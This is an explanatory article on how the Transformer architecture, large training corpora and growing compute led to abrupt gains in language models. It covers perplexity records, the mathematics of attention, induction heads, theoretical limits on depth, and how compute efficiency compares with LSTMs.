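# How the Transformer, large text collections and computing power produced abrupt gains in language models

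## What counts as a jump, and how good were language models before 2017?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and it can write by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the passage. For decades engineers used such models mainly in speech recognisers and translation systems, to select plausible word sequences. Between 2018 and 2022, programs of the same basic kind began to answer questions, summarise articles and hold conversations. These newer models use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, in which each piece of text draws information directly from other pieces through a mechanism called attention. How abrupt the change was depends on what one measures.

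### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own token, and rare words are split into fragments. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside its network. Training changes them step by step to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Training on a large, general collection of text is called pretraining.

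Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, put the training compute of two models at about 4 × 10²¹ operations each. One had 355 million parameters, and the other was almost ten times as large but was trained on far fewer tokens.

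The loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of ln p(true token, given everything before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a text runs "The company said its profit rose last quarter", and a model gives the last four words probabilities of 1/64, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The penalties are 4.16, 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. Their average, the loss, is 2.08, and the perplexity is 8, which means the model did as well on average as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words. Half of the total penalty comes from "profit". If the model had given that word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would have been 4.

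A model that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 words has a perplexity of 10,000, and one that is always certain and always right has a perplexity of 1. No model gets near 1 on unseen prose, because writers can often choose between several plausible next words.

Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same test text, split into the same units. Even then, the same percentage cut in perplexity can mean different percentage cuts in loss. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues pointed out in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (2011) that a 20% cut in perplexity is a 4.8% cut in loss for a model that starts at a perplexity of 100, but only 3.6% for one that starts at 500.

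### From counting words to recurrent networks

In experiments published in 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people do the job of a language model by guessing a text letter by letter. From the number of attempts they needed, he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, compared with about 4.75 if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. The large gap meant that a machine could, in principle, predict much of English text from the letters that came before.

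The usual language model was the n-gram model, essentially a table of counts. A trigram model takes the last two words, looks up how often each word followed that pair in its training text, and turns those counts into probabilities for the next word. Most longer word sequences never occur in the training text, so the model also needs smoothing, a rule that moves some probability to sequences with no count.

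These models can be compared with their successors on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with about 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. The text is in lower case, without punctuation, and has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Many groups used exactly the same version, which Mikolov and colleagues called quite rare in the field. With the best smoothing method, Kneser-Ney, their trigram model had a test perplexity of 148.3. Extending the window to five words lowered this only to 141.2, because long sequences seldom repeat. Adding a cache, which raises the probability of words that appeared recently, lowered it further to 125.7.

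Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a neural network in 2003. The network represented each word as a list of learned numbers and predicted the next word from the lists for the last few words. What it learned about "profit rose" could then carry over to "earnings climbed". In the 2011 comparison, a close copy of this design reached 141.8, no better than counting. But averaged with the five-word model it reached 114.8, so the two must have made rather different mistakes.

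A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so it isn't limited to a fixed window of text. In 2011, Mikolov and colleagues reached a perplexity of 124.7 with a single recurrent network and 79.4 with a blend of nearly all their models. The LSTM, the best-known recurrent design, adds gates that control what the memory keeps and what it overwrites. On a text this small, it tended to memorise the training data. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), the best plain LSTM that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals could train had 200 units per layer and a perplexity of 114.5. They then applied dropout, which sets a random part of the network's signals to zero at each training step. This allowed them to use 1,500 units per layer, and the perplexity fell to 78.4. That single network trained in a day on one graphics processor and did slightly better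 than the 2011 blend.

It still could not write. Prompted with "The meaning of life is", the network continued "nearly in the first several months before the government was addressing such a move". The phrases are grammatical for a few words at a time and add up to nothing. (A million words of business news is also not much to learn from.)

### The Penn Treebank series

LSTMs kept improving after the Transformer paper. Two months later, in August 2017, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) lowered perplexity to 57.3 with an ordinary LSTM and better protection against memorising. The following year, *FRAGE* (Gong and colleagues, 2018) lowered it to 46.54 using dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps adjusting its parameters as it reads the test text. Without dynamic evaluation, the figure was 53.31. OpenAI followed with GPT-2, described in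 *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), and GPT-3 a little over a year later.

| Year | Model | Test perplexity | Loss | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Five-word counts, Kneser-Ney | 141.2 | 4.95 | Penn Treebank only | Mikolov and colleagues |
| 2011 | Recurrent network | 124.7 | 4.83 | Penn Treebank only | Mikolov and colleagues |
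| 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 78.4 | 4.36 | Penn Treebank only | Zaremba and colleagues |
| 2017 | Better-regularised LSTM | 57.3 | 4.05 | Penn Treebank only | Merity and colleagues |
| 2018 | LSTM, adapting during the test | 46.54 | 3.84 | Penn Treebank only | Gong and colleagues |
| 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.76 | 3.58 | 40 GB of web text | Radford and colleagues |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 20.50 | 3.02 | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia | Brown and colleagues |

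The last two rows come from a different kind of experiment. OpenAI did not train either model on the Penn Treebank's training section, but trained both on thousands of times more text than the LSTMs. That text could have included the test articles. Radford and colleagues checked for GPT-2 and found that 0.88% of the test's eight-word sequences also occur in its training data, compared with 2.67% in the Penn Treebank's own training section, so copying is a poor explanation for GPT-2's score. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues dropped several other benchmarks because their text was in the training data, but kept this one because it predates the modern internet.

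Comparing perplexities can also mislead when models predict different units of text. When Wang, Li and Smola (2019), in *Language Models with Transformers*, gave an LSTM a vocabulary of word fragments instead of whole words, its perplexity improved by 17.8 points, probably for that reason alone. Their best Transformer, which started from a pretrained network, reached 31.34 per fragment, which looks better than GPT-2's result but isn't comparable with it. Radford and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing GPT-2's total penalty by the number of original words. They also used reversible rules to undo some of the Treebank's odd formatting, which improved perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-2 would still beat the 2018 record without that gain.

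Models trained only on the Penn Treebank improved slowly. *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a modified LSTM, brought the record perplexity down to 44.8, and *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling* (2021) brought it to 44.61. The lowest entry in NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of results, is 42.9, from 2022. The total improvement was less than four points in four years. The Transformer alone did not help much either. *Mogrifier LSTM* reported that a Transformer variant trained on the Penn Treebank only matched a well-tuned ordinary LSTM. Even with web text, the smallest version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 65.85, worse than the LSTM of 2017. On this test, at least, the big gain needed both outside text and a large model.

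GPT-2 also did not improve on the best results everywhere. In 2019, specialised models still did better where specialised text was plentiful. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 42.16 (lower is better), when the record was already 21.8. A model based on counts of five-word sequences had scored 67.6 when Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2013. Radford and colleagues attributed GPT-2's result to the size of the benchmark's training set and the shuffling of its sentences, which destroys any longer context.

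Progress was therefore slow in the counting era, but slow in the LSTM years only compared with what followed. The loss fell by about 0.14 a year from the single recurrent network of 2011 to the record of 2018, or by roughly half that if measured from the 2011 blend. Over the next twenty months, up to GPT-3, it fell by about 0.5 a year. Forecasters have since disputed whether GPT-3 broke the earlier trend.

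### What each model added, 2017 to 2022

Perplexity gives little indication of what a model is good for, but the sequence of systems shows this. The Transformer, introduced in June 2017, was a translation system. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), it had six layers to encode the source sentence and six to produce the translation. It translated better than recurrent systems with less training.

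OpenAI's GPT-1 (June 2018) applied the Transformer to pretraining. After learning to predict text, one network could take on many different tasks with a little extra training on each, called fine-tuning. Earlier systems had usually needed a design built for each task. OpenAI also noticed that even before fine-tuning, accuracy on tasks like multiple-choice questions rose steadily as the language model improved, although a very simple baseline still beat the model at question answering. Google's BERT (October 2018) learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, which made it better than GPT-1 at tasks such as reading comprehension but ill-suited to writing.

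GPT-2 (February 2019) performed tasks without fine-tuning. On CoQA, a test of questions about a document, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. It could also write coherent text for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable, and lists errors such as descriptions of fires burning under water. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly.

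GPT-3 (May 2020) raised the CoQA score to 81.5 in the same setting, without worked examples of the task. The novelty was how much it improved when given a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. On the trivia test TriviaQA, examples raised its score from 64.3% to 71.2%, above the best fine-tuned systems that also had no documents to consult. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, below their 36.6%.

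ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI made it by further training a successor of GPT-3 on human demonstrations and human ratings of its answers. GPT-3 had often needed a carefully built prompt, but ChatGPT users could just ask for something, and ask again if the answer was wrong. Some of what the public saw as a sudden gain in ability was therefore greater ease of use.

### Three kinds of jump

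A jump over time is a sudden gain relative to past years, such as the fall in the record perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 46.54 to 20.50 in twenty months.

A jump with scale is a sudden gain relative to smaller models of the same kind. One possible jump appeared on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost 20% and raised that of GPT-3 by 10%. GPT-3 could therefore use examples that small models could not. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the name "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that starts from physics, defines emergence by novelty and notes that nobody has established discontinuity as a requirement. An ability that is new in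 large models may therefore have developed gradually over the sizes in between, rather than in a jump.

A jump during training happens within a single run. In 2022 a group at OpenAI described small Transformers that memorized tables of modular arithmetic, kept failing on unseen sums for a long stretch of training, and then fairly quickly began to get them right.

Performance can jump from one year to the next even when it improves smoothly with scale. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and their Penn Treebank perplexities fell steadily with size, from 65.85 to 47.33, 40.31 and 35.76. If OpenAI had released one size a year, progress over time would have looked steady too. GPT-3's loss was close to the smooth curve relating smaller models' loss to training compute, but its perplexity was 15 points lower than GPT-2's because OpenAI had gone from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion in a single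 step. A jump over time may therefore reflect only a sudden, large increase in spending.

A jump in ability between smaller and larger models also doesn't imply a jump during training. Each point on a scaling curve is a separate, fully trained model. An ability that only the largest model has may have built up slowly over that model's training. Conversely, every model in a family might acquire a skill abruptly, at different points in training, and a comparison of the finished models would show no jump. To detect jumps during training, researchers have to save copies of a model as it trains and test each one.

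## How does a stack of attention layers process text?

Attention was first developed to fix a problem in machine translation. In 2014 the newest systems joined two recurrent networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The decoder received only the encoder's memory after the last source word. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a memory of 8,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

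### The fixed-size memory and the first attention

*On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that such networks translated short sentences fairly well and long ones much worse. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) give an example in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. The source sentence explained that a doctor has the right to admit patients to a hospital because of "his status as a health care worker". The network translated the beginning well, but by the end of its French version, this right depended on somebody's state of health.

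Their remedy was to keep the encoder's memory at every source word, not just the last. Before the decoder writes a word, a small network scores how well each source position fits the decoder's current state. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the stored memories. The scoring network is trained with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which words correspond. In translating "European Economic Area" into French, the model gave the most weight to "Area" when writing "zone", then to "Economic" and "European" for the next two words.

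Bahdanau and colleagues compared English–French translation systems by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. When the systems were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. A system with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, higher than the network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

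Even with a fixed-size memory and no attention, one of Sutskever and colleagues' networks scored 30.59 BLEU, above the 28.45 that Bahdanau and colleagues reached with attention after longer training. The comparison isn't clean, because the first network was large and had a bigger vocabulary. That network also coped well with long sentences because its encoder read the source sentence backwards, which put the first source words next to the first words of the translation. This change alone raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Apparently much of the difficulty came from the distance between related words, which attention also removes.

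### From tokens to queries, keys and values

Bahdanau's system still read and wrote with recurrent networks. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. Their translation system had an encoder and a decoder, but GPT-style language models use a single stack of layers, which is the version described below.

The model first looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. In the 2017 base model it has 512 entries. Each attention head then multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. For a whole text at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the calculation is:

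Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results for that query.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With the base model's 64 entries, typical scores without the division would be around 8 or −8. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes to the parameters would hardly alter the result, so training would have difficulty improving them.

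A language model must also not have access to the token it has to predict. The program therefore sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives those tokens zero weight.

In this example, the three tokens are "Anna", "fed" and "her", and their queries and keys have four entries, so √d = 2. The numbers are invented, but a real model would learn them. The query of "her" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The keys are (2, 1, 0, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1, 1, 1) for "fed" and (0, 0, 1, −1) for "her". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing these by √d gives 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each result by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

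If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "her" is

0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335)

Two thirds of the weight is on "Anna", so most of what "her" receives comes from there. Without the division by 2, "Anna" would have had 87%. Giving "fed" the query (1, 0, 0, 0) completes the calculation:

| Token receiving information | Weight on "Anna" | Weight on "fed" | Weight on "her" | Output |
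|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| "fed" | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | (0.731, 0.269) |
| "her" | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | (0.755, 0.335) |

No row depends on another, so a graphics processor can calculate all of them at the same time.

### The rest of the layer

A single head blends everything it collects into one average. The base model therefore has eight heads per layer, each with its own matrices and 64-entry queries, keys and values. Together they require about as much computation as one full-width head. Vaswani and colleagues found that using a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and that using 32 very narrow heads also did slightly worse. Some heads in the trained model had recognisable functions. For example, two in the fifth layer apparently connected "its" with the thing it referred to.

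After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. In the base model, it expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. This network has about 2.1 million parameters per layer, twice as many as the layer's self-attention.

Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, through what engineers call a residual connection. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out a layer of a modern model as follows, where h is the set of token vectors and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size:

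a = Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = h + a

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

(The 2017 model applied the rescaling after each addition.) The vector is a running total of the original token and everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since a later layer can use what any earlier layer added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

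The token vectors don't yet encode word order. Without the rule against attending to later tokens, shuffling a sentence would leave every token's attention output unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position code, made of sine and cosine waves of many lengths, to each token's vector at the start. Moving a fixed number of places always changes the code by the same linear operation, so they expected the model to learn rules like "one token back" easily. Position codes learned in training worked almost equally well.

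### Copying with two layers

To learn why Transformers stack attention layers instead of using one very wide layer, Elhage and colleagues studied tiny attention-only Transformers that were small enough to analyze in detail. With one layer, the model amounted to a table of word pairs plus patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an A somewhere earlier makes C more likely after B. This is close to the counting models of earlier decades, except that it can skip over words.

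Two-layer models could do something else. When a sequence of the form "A B … A" came up, they predicted B, even if A and B had never stood together in the training text. Suppose a story runs "Mr Quill coughed. Mr". Leaving out the full stop, the positions look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | Quill | coughed | Mr |
| Added by the first-layer head | – | "after Mr" | "after Quill" | "after coughed" |

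A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position. The vector for "Quill", at position 2, then includes the information that the previous token was "Mr". When "Mr" appears again at position 4, a head in the second layer forms its query from "Mr" and its keys from the previous-token information at each position. The query best matches the key at position 2, so the head copies "Quill" from there to position 4, which raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. Elhage and colleagues named this second head an induction head.

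The first layer's marks are essential because they give B and the second A information in common. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the two share none at the start, so a query built from one cannot find the other.

Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation on random tokens, repeated three times in the same order. Nothing a model had learned about which words go together could help, and the induction heads still found the right places. There is also a second way to build the circuit, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out. The first-layer head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the second-layer head uses this to reach the token one place further along.

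This is a very simple case of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads also play a major role in the general ability, including in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that these heads form abruptly during training.

### What one layer cannot do cheaply

The tiny models show that two layers learn to copy. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single layer would have to be very big to do the same. Its number of heads, multiplied by its width and by the bits of precision per number, must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

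The proof turns copying into a game. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob has a number i and must name Alice's i-th bit after a single message from her. Alice doesn't know i, so she has to send at least k bits. Alice writes her bits in a row with a slot before each one. Bob puts a question mark in slot i and zeros in the other slots, then adds another question mark at the end of the sequence. A network that copies correctly must output the bit that followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob needs.

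In a one-layer Transformer, a head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all tokens. The final token is always a question mark, so Alice knows the query and can add up her own tokens' contribution without knowing what is in Bob's slots. She sends Bob these subtotals, and he adds his own to get the answer. Her message takes roughly heads × width × precision bits. The game can't be won with a message much shorter than k bits, so this product can't be much less than k.

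The trick fails with a second layer because Alice's tokens already contain information from Bob's slots when they reach it, so she can no longer calculate her share alone.

This result concerns how the required model size grows with the length of the text, so it doesn't rule out a single layer copying within one sentence. Eight heads with 64 numbers of 32 bits each come to 16,384 bits, far more than the number of tokens in a sentence. One-layer models still seem to do worse in practice than the theorem implies. Sanford and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one-layer models were difficult to train on this task and two-layer models were not. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even when the match has to cover the last several tokens instead of one.

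### How depth grows with the problem

Some questions need several lookups, each starting from the result of the last. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives the example of the string "baebcabebdea", which ends in "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", and the nearest earlier "b" is followed by "c", so two lookups give the answer "c".

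Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k lookups, with one head per layer and a fixed width. The number of layers grows much more slowly than k because each added layer can double the number of lookups. Once every token carries the result of two lookups, the next layer can combine these results to cover four, the layer after that eight, and so on. The researchers also trained small Transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. Models with four layers handled up to 4 lookups, those with five handled 8 and those with six handled 16, as the formula predicts. The models' attention patterns resembled the steps of the proof.

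It is less certain that fewer layers would not be enough. The lower bound on the number of layers depends on an unproven conjecture that networks of computers need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), the known bounds that don't rely on such a conjecture cover only single layers, restricted attention patterns or more complicated tasks.

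For recurrent networks, Sanford and colleagues proved that k lookups need either k layers or a memory that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text. This distinguishes them from transformers in principle, but k⁶ is already 4,096 for four lookups, so the bound is weak for documents of ordinary length.

Other problems don't reduce to a few lookups. Imagine five cups on a table and a long list of instructions for swapping them around, where the question is which cup ends up where. This is state tracking. Under standard conjectures, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it for lists of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how far a fixed number of layers will reach. They proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a list of n instructions. By this formula 32 layers, as in a small language model,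 suffice for 64 instructions, and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which is what comes out without the rounding up.)

The guarantee is only that suitable parameters exist. To test whether training finds them, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on 100 million shuffling sequences and measured how far into a sequence accuracy stayed above 95%. Each doubling of that distance required about 4.8 more layers. By their fitted line, a 6-layer model reaches about 23 steps and a 24-layer model about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about 7 steps, so extra depth helps much more than extra width on this kind of problem, though the results come from the best of several training runs at each size.

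Unless a widely held conjecture is false, even a Transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length cannot solve some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A language model can perform more serial steps by writing out intermediate results and reading them back.

Csordás and colleagues doubt that large language models use their depth in this way. They skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, while it worked on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half affected the prediction of the current token but hardly affected later tokens, as if these layers were only refining the current prediction. The model did not use more layers for questions with more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*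 (2025) found similarly under-used depth in Qwen models of various sizes. However, Csordás and colleagues also found that, among 132 base models, deeper ones scored better even after allowing for other measures of scale. So depth helps, but probably not mainly because of the doubling schemes in the proofs.

### Attention and recurrence compared

Vaswani and colleagues argued for attention using a table that compares the computational requirements of different kinds of layer. The table omits constant factors and uses n for the number of tokens and d for the length of a token's vector. A convolution, the third kind of layer, combines each token with a fixed window of k neighbours.

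| Layer | Operations | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolution | k × n × d² | constant | logₖ n |
| Attention to r neighbours only | r × n × d | constant | n/r |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and d = 512, the first column gives 1.3 million operations for attention and 13.1 million for recurrence. The counts are equal at 512 tokens, and at 32,768 tokens attention needs 64 times as many operations as recurrence. The column makes attention look a little more efficient than it is on short texts, because it leaves out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which also grow as n × d².

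The second column matters more for training. A classical recurrent network cannot process token 50 before it has finished token 49, however many processors it has. A Transformer layer processes all the tokens together during training because the whole text is already available, but when generating text it also has to work one token at a time. The third column matters for learning because the signal that corrects the parameters travels back along the same path as the information, and is harder to learn from over a long path. The path between the first and last words of a 50-word sentence is 49 steps in a recurrent layer and one in an attention layer.

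Attention gives the model direct access to every earlier token, but the model has to keep all of their keys and values in memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts this memory at 512 MiB for one full attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model reading 32,000 tokens. A modern recurrent layer of comparable size needs about 1 MiB, however long the text is.

That is one reason recurrence has come back. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that newer language models increasingly mix attention and recurrent layers. Unlike LSTMs, these recurrent layers have linear updates, which allows training in parallel. Some of them are closely related to attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that an attention head without the softmax is equivalent to a recurrent network that stores d² + d numbers.

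Merrill and colleagues' model has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers replace layers in a closely matched Transformer that could attend only to nearby tokens. The model reached the same score as that Transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. Recurrent layers are good at state tracking but poor at exact recall, while the reverse is true of attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such mixed models the recurrent layers compute the query and the attention layers use it to retrieve the right token, so exact lookup over a long text still depends on attention even when most of the layers are recurrent.

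### The translation results of 2017

The first evidence for the Transformer came from two translation benchmarks, on which Vaswani and colleagues compared a base model of 65 million parameters and a big model of 213 million with the best earlier systems. Several of those systems were ensembles, which average the predictions of multiple networks.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute, German (FLOP) | Training compute, French (FLOP) |
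|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Google's recurrent system, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Convolutional, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is clearer than the French one. The base model trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors and beat every earlier system, using less than a twentieth of the compute of the best ensemble. In French, the base model did worse than its rivals, and the big model's lead was small. The big model may not have beaten the ensembles, because its score is 41.0 in the text of the paper but 41.8 in the abstract and the table. The compute figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the training time by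 the number of processors and an assumed speed for each type.

Adding layers improved results only up to a point. On a separate German test, the model scored 23.7 with two layers, 25.3 with four, 25.8 with six and 25.5 with eight. A four-layer Transformer also did well at a different task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. Trained on only 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100, close to the 91.7 of the best specialised system trained on the same data.

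The 2017 gain was about two points of translation quality in one language pair, achieved with much less computation. The big model trained for three and a half days on a single machine. Only a few years later, the 355-million-parameter model in Brown and colleagues' compute estimates used more than 170 times as many operations.

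## Why do Transformers gain more from computing power than recurrent networks?

The Transformer had two advantages over the recurrent networks of 2017. It performed more operations per second on the same graphics processors, which saved time, and it lowered the loss further with the same number of operations. The second advantage seems to have grown with the training budget, so it matters more for explaining the gains that came once companies began to spend heavily on training.

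### Training on all positions at once

A recurrent network updates its memory by a rule of the form

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the vector for token number t, and hₜ is the memory after the network has read that token. Each step has to wait for the previous one, which suits a graphics processor badly. Such a processor has thousands of arithmetic units working side by side, and it is fast only when there are enough independent calculations to occupy them.

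Training on many texts at once creates work that can be done in parallel. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of how loss depends on scale, mostly used batches of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each. A Transformer layer can process all 524,288 tokens of such a batch together, so one pass yields about half a million predictions to learn from. An LSTM layer would need 1,024 consecutive steps, each covering 512 tokens. Bigger batches would let it process more tokens per step, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits batch size, especially when the sequences are long.

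A recurrent network can lose a lot of time waiting for each step to finish before it starts the next. When Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way to calculate the steps in parallel, their program ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step version. The network does the same job either way, so it runs faster but learns no more from each token.

### Compute-equivalent gain

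Researchers compare learning by counting operations instead of hours. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an LSTM needs 8 × 10¹⁶ operations to reach a certain loss and a Transformer needs 10¹⁶, the Transformer's gain is 8.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the 2017 translation results to estimate the Transformer's gain at a factor of 20 to 50. The lower figure compares the compute used by the base Transformer and the convolutional ensemble for German, and the upper figure compares the big Transformer and the ensemble for French. Neither ratio is strong evidence about recurrence, because both comparisons are with convolutional networks, and an ensemble uses several times as much compute as a single network. Vaswani and colleagues also estimated compute from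 training time, so the ratios may include some of the Transformer's speed advantage.

A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose the loss falls as aC^(−α) with the old method and as bC^(−β) with the new one, where C is the training compute. (These formulas usually describe the loss above a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable.) If the old method uses compute C and the new one matches it with C/f, then f is the gain, and

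aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β)

Collecting the powers of C on one side gives

f^β = (a/b) C^(β−α)

and taking the power 1/β of both sides gives

f = (a/b)^(1/β) C^(1−α/β)

When α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. When β is larger than α, the power 1 − α/β is positive, so the gain grows with compute as long as the two formulas hold. On logarithmic axes, the two loss curves are straight lines that run parallel in the first case and move apart in the second.

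### The LSTM experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which case applies. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Both were trained on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 tokens of training text per parameter. For each kind of network, they tried eight learning rates, which set how much the parameters change at each step, at each of eleven sizes. The LSTMs had a single layer because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size.

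The researchers took 1.9 as the floor, subtracted it from each loss, and fitted curves to the best results at each level of compute:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

With these numbers, the gain is proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's budget grows tenfold. For an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations, the gain is about 14, so a Transformer could match that LSTM with about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the curves also held for much smaller budgets, they would cross near 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM would be the better choice below that. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

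| Point of comparison | LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor) | 7.9 | Within the range of the experiments |
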